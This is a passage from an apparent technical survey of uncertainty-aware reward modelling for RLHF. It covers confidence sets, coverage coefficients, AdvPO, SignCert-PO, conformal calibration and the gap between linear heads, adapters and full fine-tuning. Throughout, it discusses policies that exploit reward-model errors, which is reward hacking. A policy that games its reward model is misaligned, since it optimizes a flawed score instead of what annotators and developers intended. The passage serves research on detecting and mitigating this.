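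The least favourable reward for this policy is r̂ with every score scaled down by 46 per cent. Scaling the scores down by 100 per cent would give the constant reward, so the constant-reward test determines whether the set can certify an improvement for a policy that keeps to the recorded responses.

New responses can move a policy's average features in directions where the recorded differences are small. If those differences are a tenth of their usual size, the interval for a step of the same length is ten times as wide.

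### Coverage coefficients by class

The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues uses a coverage coefficient C, which compares a reward's error under the target policy with its error on the comparison data. C measures the same effect for any class of rewards. The half-width is roughly C times the tolerated root-mean-square error, which is 0.57 in the running example at w = 0.2.

For a linear head, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m), where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons. The same formula holds for an adapter that stays close enough to the pretrained weights, with gradients in place of features. An unrestricted class has no features, and a reward function in it can be wrong on one response and right on all others. The values below treat the 62,000 recorded comparisons as the data distribution.

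| Class | Choosing between recorded responses | One typical recorded pair | A new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head with 4,096 features | at most 0.5 | 64 | finite if the comparisons vary in every feature direction |
| Rank-1 adapters on every matrix, linearized | at most 0.5 | up to 249 | infinite if its gradient has a component that no comparison covers |
| Unrestricted | at most 0.5 | 249 | infinite |

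The value 249 is √62,000, because a reward that is wrong by 1 on one comparison and correct on the rest has a root-mean-square error of 1/249. An adapter with 2.6 million weights can reach this value because its gradient differences can be linearly independent across all 62,000 comparisons. Limiting the rank therefore improves coverage little as long as the weights still outnumber the comparisons. Limiting the length of the update helps more. C remains infinite, but the error on a new response is at most twice that limit times the size of the part of the response's gradient that the data don't cover.

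Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how far a reward model's weights must move before a response's score crosses the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. They prove that, to first order, this distance is at least as large when only the head can move as when every weight can move. Uncertainty in the head alone therefore understates how easily a ranking can change, but it is still a reasonable guide to which rankings are fragile. In their experiments, the head-only distance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with robustness to random changes in all the weights.

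For an unrestricted class and a continuing source of new comparisons, C depends on the probability ratio between the target policy and the policy that supplied the data. This ratio grows exponentially with the length of a response. If the target policy gives each word of a 200-word response a probability 10 per cent higher than the data policy does, the ratio is 190 million and C can reach its square root, about 14,000. Theorists often avoid this problem by making assumptions that rule it out. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), one earlier pessimistic version of DPO assumed that the reference policy had generated the data, and another assumed access to a policy whose ratio to the data is small.

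### Uncertainty estimates in practice

Practical methods attach an uncertainty estimate u to each score r and report the interval r ± βu, where β is a multiplier. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, compare four ways of computing u:

- **Bayesian linear head.** One linear head on frozen features, with a normal prior on its weights. The estimate u is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is now the feature vector of a single response.
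- **Ensemble of small networks.** Twenty heads with two layers each, on the same frozen features. The estimate is the standard deviation of their scores.
- **Ensemble of adapters.** Eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own linear head.
- **Dropout.** A policy trained with DPO, whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. Switching off random features before the final layer 20 times gives 20 scores for each response.

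The experiments started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensembles and dropout needed more computation, so the largest models used with them had 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, and two others with 77,000 and 273,000. All final tests used RewardBench, a standard collection of test comparisons for reward models.

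The main measure of accuracy counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

(confident and right)/(right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong)/(wrong + 0.2 × right).

No method had the highest score everywhere. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the features frozen gained a lot from starting with a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. (Any overlap between the 26 million comparisons and those used to fit the head would make the uncertainty estimate too small.)

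Yang and colleagues also measure calibration. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed preference frequencies, stayed below 0.10. A similar measure for the intervals, the average amount by which observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds, typically stayed below 0.04 but rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model.

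These figures are weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough. Every test pair enters the calculation in both orders, so overestimates and underestimates balance exactly. A model with zero-width intervals would therefore have an interval error of exactly half its calibration error, or 0.04 for a calibration error of 0.08. Interval error is also averaged over groups of pairs with similar bounds, so it can miss large errors on individual responses.

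The multiplier β was 2 for the small networks and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The Bayesian head also leaves the logistic weights out of H, which makes u smaller by a factor of √w. With w = 0.2, β = 0.5 amounts to 0.22 standard errors of a feature difference, compared with 1.96 for a pointwise 95 per cent interval and 64 for the likelihood set. The intervals for pairs are somewhat wider than the figure of 0.22 implies, because the method adds the two responses' uncertainties, including the shared part that would cancel in the difference.

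### Where the multiplier comes from

An ensemble's spread is not necessarily a standard error. If several linear heads train to convergence on the same comparisons with the same penalty, they all reach the same weights and the spread is zero. Differences between members come from random starting weights, early stopping, or different samples of the data. Yang and colleagues can add a penalty that keeps each head close to its own starting weights, so the spread depends partly on the strength of that penalty. An error that every member shares does not add to the spread. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which policies exploited such errors.

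Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a formula for the multiplier. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable and let an adversary change its distribution, at a cost of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The worst case for the policy is an effective reward of

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)].

This approaches the ensemble's mean score as β grows and the lowest score of any member as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). They then set β to the coefficient already used to penalize the policy for departing from the reference policy, so there is no multiplier to tune.

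With a coefficient of 0.05 and the standard error of 0.57 from the running example, the penalty is 3.3, or 5.7 standard errors. But the paper acknowledges that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. The developer chooses the coefficient in the training objective based on how far the policy should move. That choice does not reflect the number of comparisons or the size of the class, so the probability that the resulting interval contains the true reward is unknown. Hahami and colleagues also suggest that tuned multipliers in earlier methods may have been compensating for badly calibrated uncertainty estimates.

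### AdvPO

AdvPO, introduced in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024), is the closest practical counterpart to the pessimistic policy of Zhu and colleagues. It trains a complete reward model, then treats only the final linear layer as uncertain. The uncertainty for a response with feature vector e is b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M is the sum of eeᵀ over all recorded responses plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.

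AdvPO applies this to the average over the policy's responses. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as the ones annotators preferred. During training, the method subtracts b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the estimated improvement. This penalty is smaller than one computed for each response separately, because the interval for an average is narrower.

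The theorem behind this width assumes an infinitely wide network and drops an additive constant. A more basic problem is that M counts individual responses, but the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on feature differences. If both responses in every pair have some feature to the same degree, M is large in that direction even though the comparisons contain no information about the feature's weight. No finite b derived from the data can cover the error in that direction.

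Zhang and colleagues tune b rather than derive it. They try b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15, and keep the value for which uncertainty stops growing late in training and the reward on validation prompts is highest. Their reward model, Llama-7B, has d = 4,096 features, as in the running example. At w = 0.2, a likelihood set at half a nat per weight would need b² of at least d/(2w), or about 10,000, however many comparisons there are. A pointwise 95 per cent interval would need at least about 10. The tuned values are therefore about the size needed for an interval for one policy chosen in advance, not for one that holds for every policy the search could reach.

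The first test of the method used a larger reward model in place of the annotators, so that its scores could serve as the true reward. Under ordinary training, the estimated reward kept rising while the true reward eventually fell. With AdvPO, the true reward stayed high. The uncertainty estimate grew with the gap between estimated and true reward, and tracked that gap better than an ensemble of three smaller models did.

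They then trained on two datasets of human comparisons, one of assistant dialogues and one of summaries (TL;DR). GPT-4 judged the responses to 200 dialogue prompts and the summaries of 100 posts, and three people decided the cases where its verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. AdvPO won 31 per cent of the dialogue comparisons against ordinary training and lost 20 per cent. On summaries, it won 75 per cent and lost 18 per cent.

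Much of the gain on summaries came from the reference responses. The full method beat a version of AdvPO without them by 74 to 17 per cent. It beat ordinary training that also used the reference responses by 55 to 39 per cent on summaries and 35.5 to 25 per cent on dialogues. With so few prompts, neither of the last two differences is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

### A later replication

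Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO, so they implemented it themselves and compared it with other methods. A stronger model again supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that model preferred to a reference response.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | No uncertainty penalty | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
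| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO helped a great deal on the smallest model, hurt on another and made almost no difference on a third. On the instruction-following task, it prevented the damage caused by training without a penalty, but the final score was within two points of the model's score before reinforcement learning. The ensemble helped only on that task, though its members were smaller than the other methods' reward models. Several entries come from a single training run.

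Their own method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose score would cross the group average after a small change in the head's weights, and it can reverse the update for the most fragile ones. It does not need the comparison data, so its definition of a small change ignores which directions those data cover. It also has a tuned parameter, the share of responses to treat as unreliable.

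For every method in the table, Ono and colleagues chose the settings with the highest win rate according to the judge, measured on the evaluation prompts. A developer who relies on human annotators instead of such a judge would have to pay for new verdicts on each setting they tried.

### What a tuned multiplier guarantees

A multiplier can have a guarantee without a capacity term if the developer calibrates it on held-out data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this with conformal prediction in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their model predicts a range of possible ratings for each response, and they widen the ranges until about 90 per cent of the ratings in a held-out set fall inside them. A new rating then falls inside its range with probability at least 90 per cent, whatever the model, as long as the new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones.

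That condition fails once a policy starts to optimize the score. Even before then, the guarantee is an average over responses, so the 10 per cent whose intervals fail could be the ones with the highest scores. The method also needs numerical ratings, because a comparison does not give the reward of either response. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments only test predictions on fixed datasets, without training a policy.

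If the developer tunes the multiplier for the best final policy, as in AdvPO, the interval has no known probability of containing the true reward. The penalty can still steer the policy away from unfamiliar responses, and the multiplier does not affect which responses count as most uncertain. Any guarantee must come from testing the finished policies. With four settings and 1,000 fresh human comparisons for each resulting policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that all four true win rates are within about five percentage points of the measured ones. This guarantee applies only to the prompts and annotators in the test, and it does not depend on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates.

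## What happens if the true reward lies outside the smaller class?

A confidence set built from a linear head contains only rewards that are linear in the frozen features. If the true reward r⋆ is not one of them, the set excludes it no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. The developer cannot detect this from the size of the set, which can be very small even around the wrong reward.

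### The closest reward in the class

For a pair of responses, let p⋆ be the true probability that an annotator prefers the first, and p_r the probability that reward r predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

d(p⋆‖p_r) = p⋆ log(p⋆/p_r) + (1 − p⋆) log((1 − p⋆)/(1 − p_r))

is the extra log-loss on that pair from predicting p_r instead of p⋆. The projection r† is the reward in the class with the smallest average divergence over the pairs that annotators compare. That smallest average is the approximation gap ε, in nats per comparison. Under realizability it is zero.

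As N grows with the class fixed, the average log-loss on the recorded verdicts approaches the expected log-loss, so r̂ approaches r†. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the corresponding result for direct preference optimization (DPO), where the class consists of the rewards that the policy can express. With unlimited data, DPO finds the projection of the true reward onto this class, weighting each pair in proportion to how often annotators compared it.

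As the number of comparisons N grows, the likelihood set moves with r̂, and the misfit it allows per comparison, ζ/N, shrinks. With the linear head's slack of ζ = 2,100 nats, the allowed misfit per comparison falls from 0.034 nats at 62,000 comparisons to 0.0003 nats at 6.2 million. The set therefore shrinks toward r†, and its intervals become very narrow around incorrect values.

### The projection depends on which pairs annotators compared

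Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and close to its starting point it can only express rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). The best α depends on the mix of pairs:

| Comparisons | Best α | Gap ε (nats) | Fitted order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% first against third, 1% each of the other pairs | 0.91 | 0.018 | first, third, second |
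| One third of each pair | −0.43 | 0.14 | second, third, first |

The second response is the best, but the first mix of pairs ranks it last. Gopalan and colleagues show that when one pair dominates like this, the trained policy has a lower average reward than the starting policy, even with unlimited data.

The mix with the smaller gap gives the worse ranking. Its gap is small because annotators rarely see the two pairs that the class cannot fit. A small ε is therefore no evidence that the fitted reward is right about pairs that are rare in the data.

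Realizability can fail even when the class is unrestricted. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives every response its own free score and proves that if annotators' choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on the policy that wrote the responses. The proof uses the fact that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy. Changing how often the policy writes a response changes these averages, and scores that do not match every pair exactly cannot match both the old and the new averages.

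One of their examples has three annotators who each rank three responses consistently. Two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If the policy writes all three equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same reward. If the policy instead writes the second response 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the best fit gives the first response a 72 per cent chance of beating the third, although only one of the three annotators prefers the first.

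Munos and colleagues suggest learning a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the verdict directly. They say that such a model essentially does not depend on the sampling policy. This holds if the model can represent the true preferences, but a model from a class too restricted to do so is fitted as a projection onto that class, which again depends on the pairs sampled.

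### When more comparisons stop helping

If the developer knew ε, the confidence set could allow for it. For a linear head, the calculation measures all errors in terms of reward differences and gives each pair the logistic weight p(1 − p).

1. The projection r† is within ζ nats of r̂, so the weighted mean squared error between them is at most about 2ζ/N.
2. The average divergence between r† and r⋆ is ε, which corresponds to a weighted mean squared error of about 2ε.
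3. Because r† is the closest point in a linear class, the error in the second step is orthogonal to every direction within the class. The two squared errors therefore add up to at most 2(ζ + Nε)/N.

To cover r⋆ on the recorded pairs, the developer has to widen the slack from ζ to ζ + Nε and let the set include rewards outside the class. Per comparison, the tolerated misfit is ζ/N + ε. The table uses ζ = 2,100 and ε = 0.01:

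| Comparisons | ζ/N | ε | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 210,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The two terms are equal at 210,000 comparisons, so more comparisons can at most halve the total. At about that number, r⋆ also fits the data as well as r̂ does. With fewer comparisons, r̂ fits better, because fitting noise improves the head's fit more than being unable to represent r⋆ worsens it. With more, r⋆ fits better than every reward in the class, but the original set still excludes it.

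At 62,000 comparisons, the widened slack is 2,720 nats, still well below the limit of 12,000. For a policy that picks whichever recorded response r̂ scores higher, the certified improvement falls from 0.37 to 0.32. Unlimited data would raise that improvement only to about 0.52, compared with 0.69 if the gap were zero.

This correction works only for responses similar to those in the comparisons. The coverage coefficient accounts only for rewards in the class, which does not contain r⋆. In the three-response example, the gap is only 0.018 nats, but the fitted reward difference between the first two responses is off by 2.8.

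A guarantee for a policy whose responses fall outside the data needs a stronger assumption. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds the policy's shortfall by the sum of three terms: the error from optimizing the learned reward, a term of order √(d/n) for n comparisons and d reward weights, and 2ε_app, where ε_app is the best linear reward's largest error over all prompts and responses. More data does not reduce ε_app, and it cannot be measured from any sample of comparisons.

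*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected log-loss of a fitted reward in the same way, into a term that depends on the sample and one that depends only on the class. It then bounds the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted score. Up to a constant factor, the bound is the cube root of the mean squared reward error, so halving the squared error reduces it by only 21 per cent. If annotators clearly prefer the best response on most prompts, the exponent rises from one third towards 1, and the same error gives a smaller bound.

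### Excluding the constant reward by assumption

A narrow class can pass the constant-reward test without any data. Suppose a developer starts from a reward model that already gives four-to-one odds on every pair, a reward difference of 1.39, and allows fine-tuning to change any difference by at most 0.5. Every reward in the class then gives the response favoured by the starting model a 71 to 87 per cent chance of being preferred. The class contains no constant reward, so the confidence set can't contain one either, whichever responses the annotators choose. For a reward that is linear in its weights, the slack from the normal prior would be only about 65 nats.

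Suppose the new annotators choose at random. Over 62,000 comparisons, a constant reward would fit their verdicts about 5,900 nats better than the best reward in the class. The developer should compute the constant reward's likelihood even when that reward lies outside the class. If its log-likelihood exceeds the best fit's by more than 3 nats, the developer can reject realizability at 95 per cent confidence. If r⋆ were in the class, the best fit would do at least as well as r⋆, and a reward fixed in advance rarely beats r⋆ by that much.

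### How much rank does the true update need?

For low-rank adapters, the gap has a simple form if the model is linear in the update. The best rank-r approximation to a matrix keeps its r largest singular values. With independent standard normal inputs and half the squared error as the loss, the error floor is half the sum of the squares of the discarded values. Arunan J works through a 512 × 512 update with eight singular values of 1 and 10,000 examples. At rank 6 the floor is 1.00 and the estimation error about 0.31. At rank 8 the floor is zero and the estimation error 0.41. (The paper's introduction counts only the largest discarded value, which is too small whenever there are several.)

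The paper concludes that the best rank for ordinary fitting equals the rank of the true update, but this contradicts its own formula when some singular values are small. Each extra rank adds about 0.05 to the estimation error in this example, so a direction with a singular value below about 0.32 is better left out. In such cases, the best rank grows with the amount of data.

In real networks, adapters in different layers can combine. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, show that rank-R adapters in a linear network with L layers can change the overall map by a matrix of rank RL. The smallest achievable error is the (RL+1)th singular value of the difference between the target and the frozen model. Rank-1 adapters in 32 layers could then change the map by a matrix of rank 32.

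For transformers without skip connections, they prove that, under mild conditions, adapters with a rank of half the embedding size are enough to turn one model into any other of the same size. In the running example that is rank 2,048, and adapters of that rank on every matrix would have 5.4 billion weights. A target close to the frozen model needs a lower rank than an arbitrary one, and in their small experiments pretraining did reduce the rank required. The theorem doesn't estimate how close a pretrained language model is to human preferences.

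Zeng and Lee also prove that tuning only the later layers can fail. If the first layer has random weights and stays frozen, then with probability 1 no choice of the later layers reproduces a given one-layer target. This shows that a linear head's success depends entirely on the features. It does not show that a linear head fails on a pretrained model, whose features are far from random.

Ericsson (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a summary of a paper by Biderman and colleagues, reports that full fine-tuning on code and mathematics does not make low-rank changes to the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different singular value structures. But a full-rank change is not necessarily useful. Full fine-tuning can move weights in many directions that hardly affect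 the output, and an adapter loses little by leaving those out.

### Do adapters match full fine-tuning?

The most thorough comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning measures log-loss, the same unit as the gap. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, with adapters of rank 1 to 512. It searched for the best learning rate at each rank, since the best rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. On small and medium datasets, the adapters matched full fine-tuning. On larger ones, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of training steps that depended on the rank. Their loss then kept falling more slowly, without stopping at a distinct floor.

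The absence of a floor suggests the gap is small even at low rank, at least for these tasks. The choice of matrices mattered more. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices with about the same number of weights. In the running example, only an adapter on a single query matrix was small enough to pass the constant-reward test, but the weaker results for attention-only adapters suggest it is a poor choice.

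Thinking Machines propose that adapters match full fine-tuning if they have more trainable weights than there is information to learn. The verdicts in the running example contain at most 62,000 bits, so a rank-1 adapter on every matrix should have ample room to learn them, which is also why it can memorize them.

Direct evidence on reward models is thinner. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), from Google, reports that a pipeline using adapters for both the reward model and the policy performed comparably to full training on six datasets. Several recent comparisons cover related tasks:

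- For classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares adapters and full fine-tuning, each with a classification head. The measure is the probability that the model ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Full fine-tuning was ahead by 0.025 on one type of model and by 0.012 on another.
- *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains policies on scores from language-model judges. With the best combination of judges, full fine-tuning scored 0.330 and rank-32 adapters 0.295. With one of the single judges, the scores were 0.296 and 0.295.
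- On multilingual mathematics problems, *AdaMame* (2026) finds adapters slightly ahead, with 60.6 per cent accuracy against 59.2.

These differences are small and vary in sign, so adapters of ordinary rank probably have a small gap relative to full fine-tuning. The gap at very low ranks is less certain. In Arunan J's experiments on two-class tasks with 500 training examples, the validation loss at rank 1 was 0.02, 0.03 and 0.17 nats above the lowest loss at any rank. The fixed learning rate may account for part of the difference.

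Linear heads seem to have a larger gap, though how large is unclear. Yang and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates and found that methods with frozen features did worse than adapters when they started from a general-purpose model. But part of a head's disadvantage is estimation error. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, a penalty that favours sparse heads raised accuracy by at least 3 per cent on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.9 per cent when all the weights were trainable. The penalty cannot reduce the gap because it only shrinks the set of possible heads, so the improvement must come from less overfitting.

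Even a modest loss of accuracy matters for the confidence set. Suppose two reward models are well calibrated and each is equally confident on every pair. If one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, their log-losses differ by 0.062 nats. At that gap, the crossover comes at 34,000 comparisons, which the running example has already passed. A gap of 0.01 nats corresponds to only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. RewardBench, with 2,985 test pairs, measures a single model's accuracy to within about 1.4 points, so it could easily miss a difference that small.

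### Estimating the gap

A developer can estimate a lower limit on the gap, ε, from held-out comparisons. The developer trains a linear head and a fully fine-tuned model on the same data, then subtracts the full model's held-out log-loss from the head's to get D. The head's loss exceeds the annotators' unpredictability by ε plus estimation error, which is about half the head's number of weights divided by N, or 0.033 nats in the running example. The full model's loss cannot be below that unpredictability, so ε is at least D − 0.033 nats, apart from sampling error.

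For example, if the held-out loss is 0.56 for the head and 0.50 for the full model, the gap is at least about 0.027 nats, and the crossover comes at 78,000 comparisons or fewer. Sampling error is manageable, since about 3,000 held-out comparisons are enough to measure D to within 0.01 nats if the two models' reward differences disagree by a root-mean-square of 0.7.

Without the correction for estimation error, D is not a lower limit, because a head with no gap could still do worse than a full model that happens to need less data. The correction is unavailable for adapters, because half a nat per weight is not a valid estimate when the weights outnumber the comparisons. The developer can instead repeat the comparison with more data to see whether the difference persists, which points to a gap, or shrinks, which points to estimation error.

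Published comparisons of reward models rarely allow this calculation. A common difficulty is unequal training. *Less is Enough* (2026), for example, trains reward models on Llama-3.1-8B with only the head trainable and with rank-16 adapters, but the head gets five passes over the data and the adapters one. No published study seems to compare held-out log-loss for a head, an adapter and full fine-tuning on the same human comparisons.

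To test realizability formally with the split-sample method, one can train the full model on half the data and fit the head to the other half. If the full model's log-likelihood on that second half is more than 3 nats higher than the head's, the test rejects the hypothesis that r⋆ is linear in the features. The test has little power at realistic sizes because the head is fitted to the same verdicts used in the test. With 31,000 comparisons, this lowers the head's average loss by about 0.066 nats, so the test would miss a gap of 0.01 nats.

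None of these methods gives an upper limit, because full fine-tuning may itself be far from the truth. Repeated annotation can supply one. Ask two new annotators, independently, to judge each of a set of fresh pairs. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if they prefer the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p̂ be the model's prediction. For each pair, the expected value of

(p̂ − y₁)(p̂ − y₂)

is exactly (p̂ − p⋆)², since the two annotators' deviations from p⋆ are independent and average to zero. The mean over many pairs estimates the squared error in the preference probabilities without any larger model for comparison. It works even if no Bradley-Terry reward describes the annotators.

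Dividing the result by 2p̂(1 − p̂) converts it approximately to nats. If the model gives four-to-one odds on every pair, 10,000 pairs with two verdicts each are enough to estimate the total error to within about 0.01 nats. This requires 20,000 new verdicts, about a third of the original dataset. The total error includes estimation error, so it is an upper limit on ε. For a head with a gap of 0.01, the total would be about 0.043.

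### Enlarging the class as data accumulate

A fixed class eventually reaches its crossover, but the developer can plan a sequence of nested classes and move to a larger one as comparisons accumulate. Suppose the gap is inversely proportional to the number of weights k, and equals 0.01 at k = 4,096. At half a nat per weight, the misfit per comparison is

k/(2N) + 41/k,

which is smallest at k = √(82N). With 62,000 comparisons the best size is about 2,300 weights, fewer than the full head has. With a million it is about 9,100, and the total is 0.009 nats instead of 0.012 for the original head. The total now falls towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/√N.

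The true gap may shrink much more slowly than this, and it is not obvious which class to try after a linear head. A compressed update to all layers is a candidate, since it adds only a few thousand nats. Gopalan and colleagues take a related approach with AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables so that the fitted reward can leave the class in a controlled way. AuxDPO consistently beat ordinary DPO on held-out human preferences, which suggests that the restriction had made ordinary DPO worse. In a confidence set, the extra variables would add to the slack.

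One could also keep the small search class and enlarge only the candidate class until it contains r⋆. But this also brings back rewards that memorize the verdicts, so the confidence set is again of little use for new responses.

Collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses addresses the problem more directly. It changes the projection, because the class then has to fit the pairs that the policy produces. In the three-response example, moving from the first mix of pairs to the second ranks the best response first again, although the measured gap rises from 0.018 to 0.14. The developer has to repeat this as the policy changes, since each new policy may produce responses on which the latest projection is wrong.
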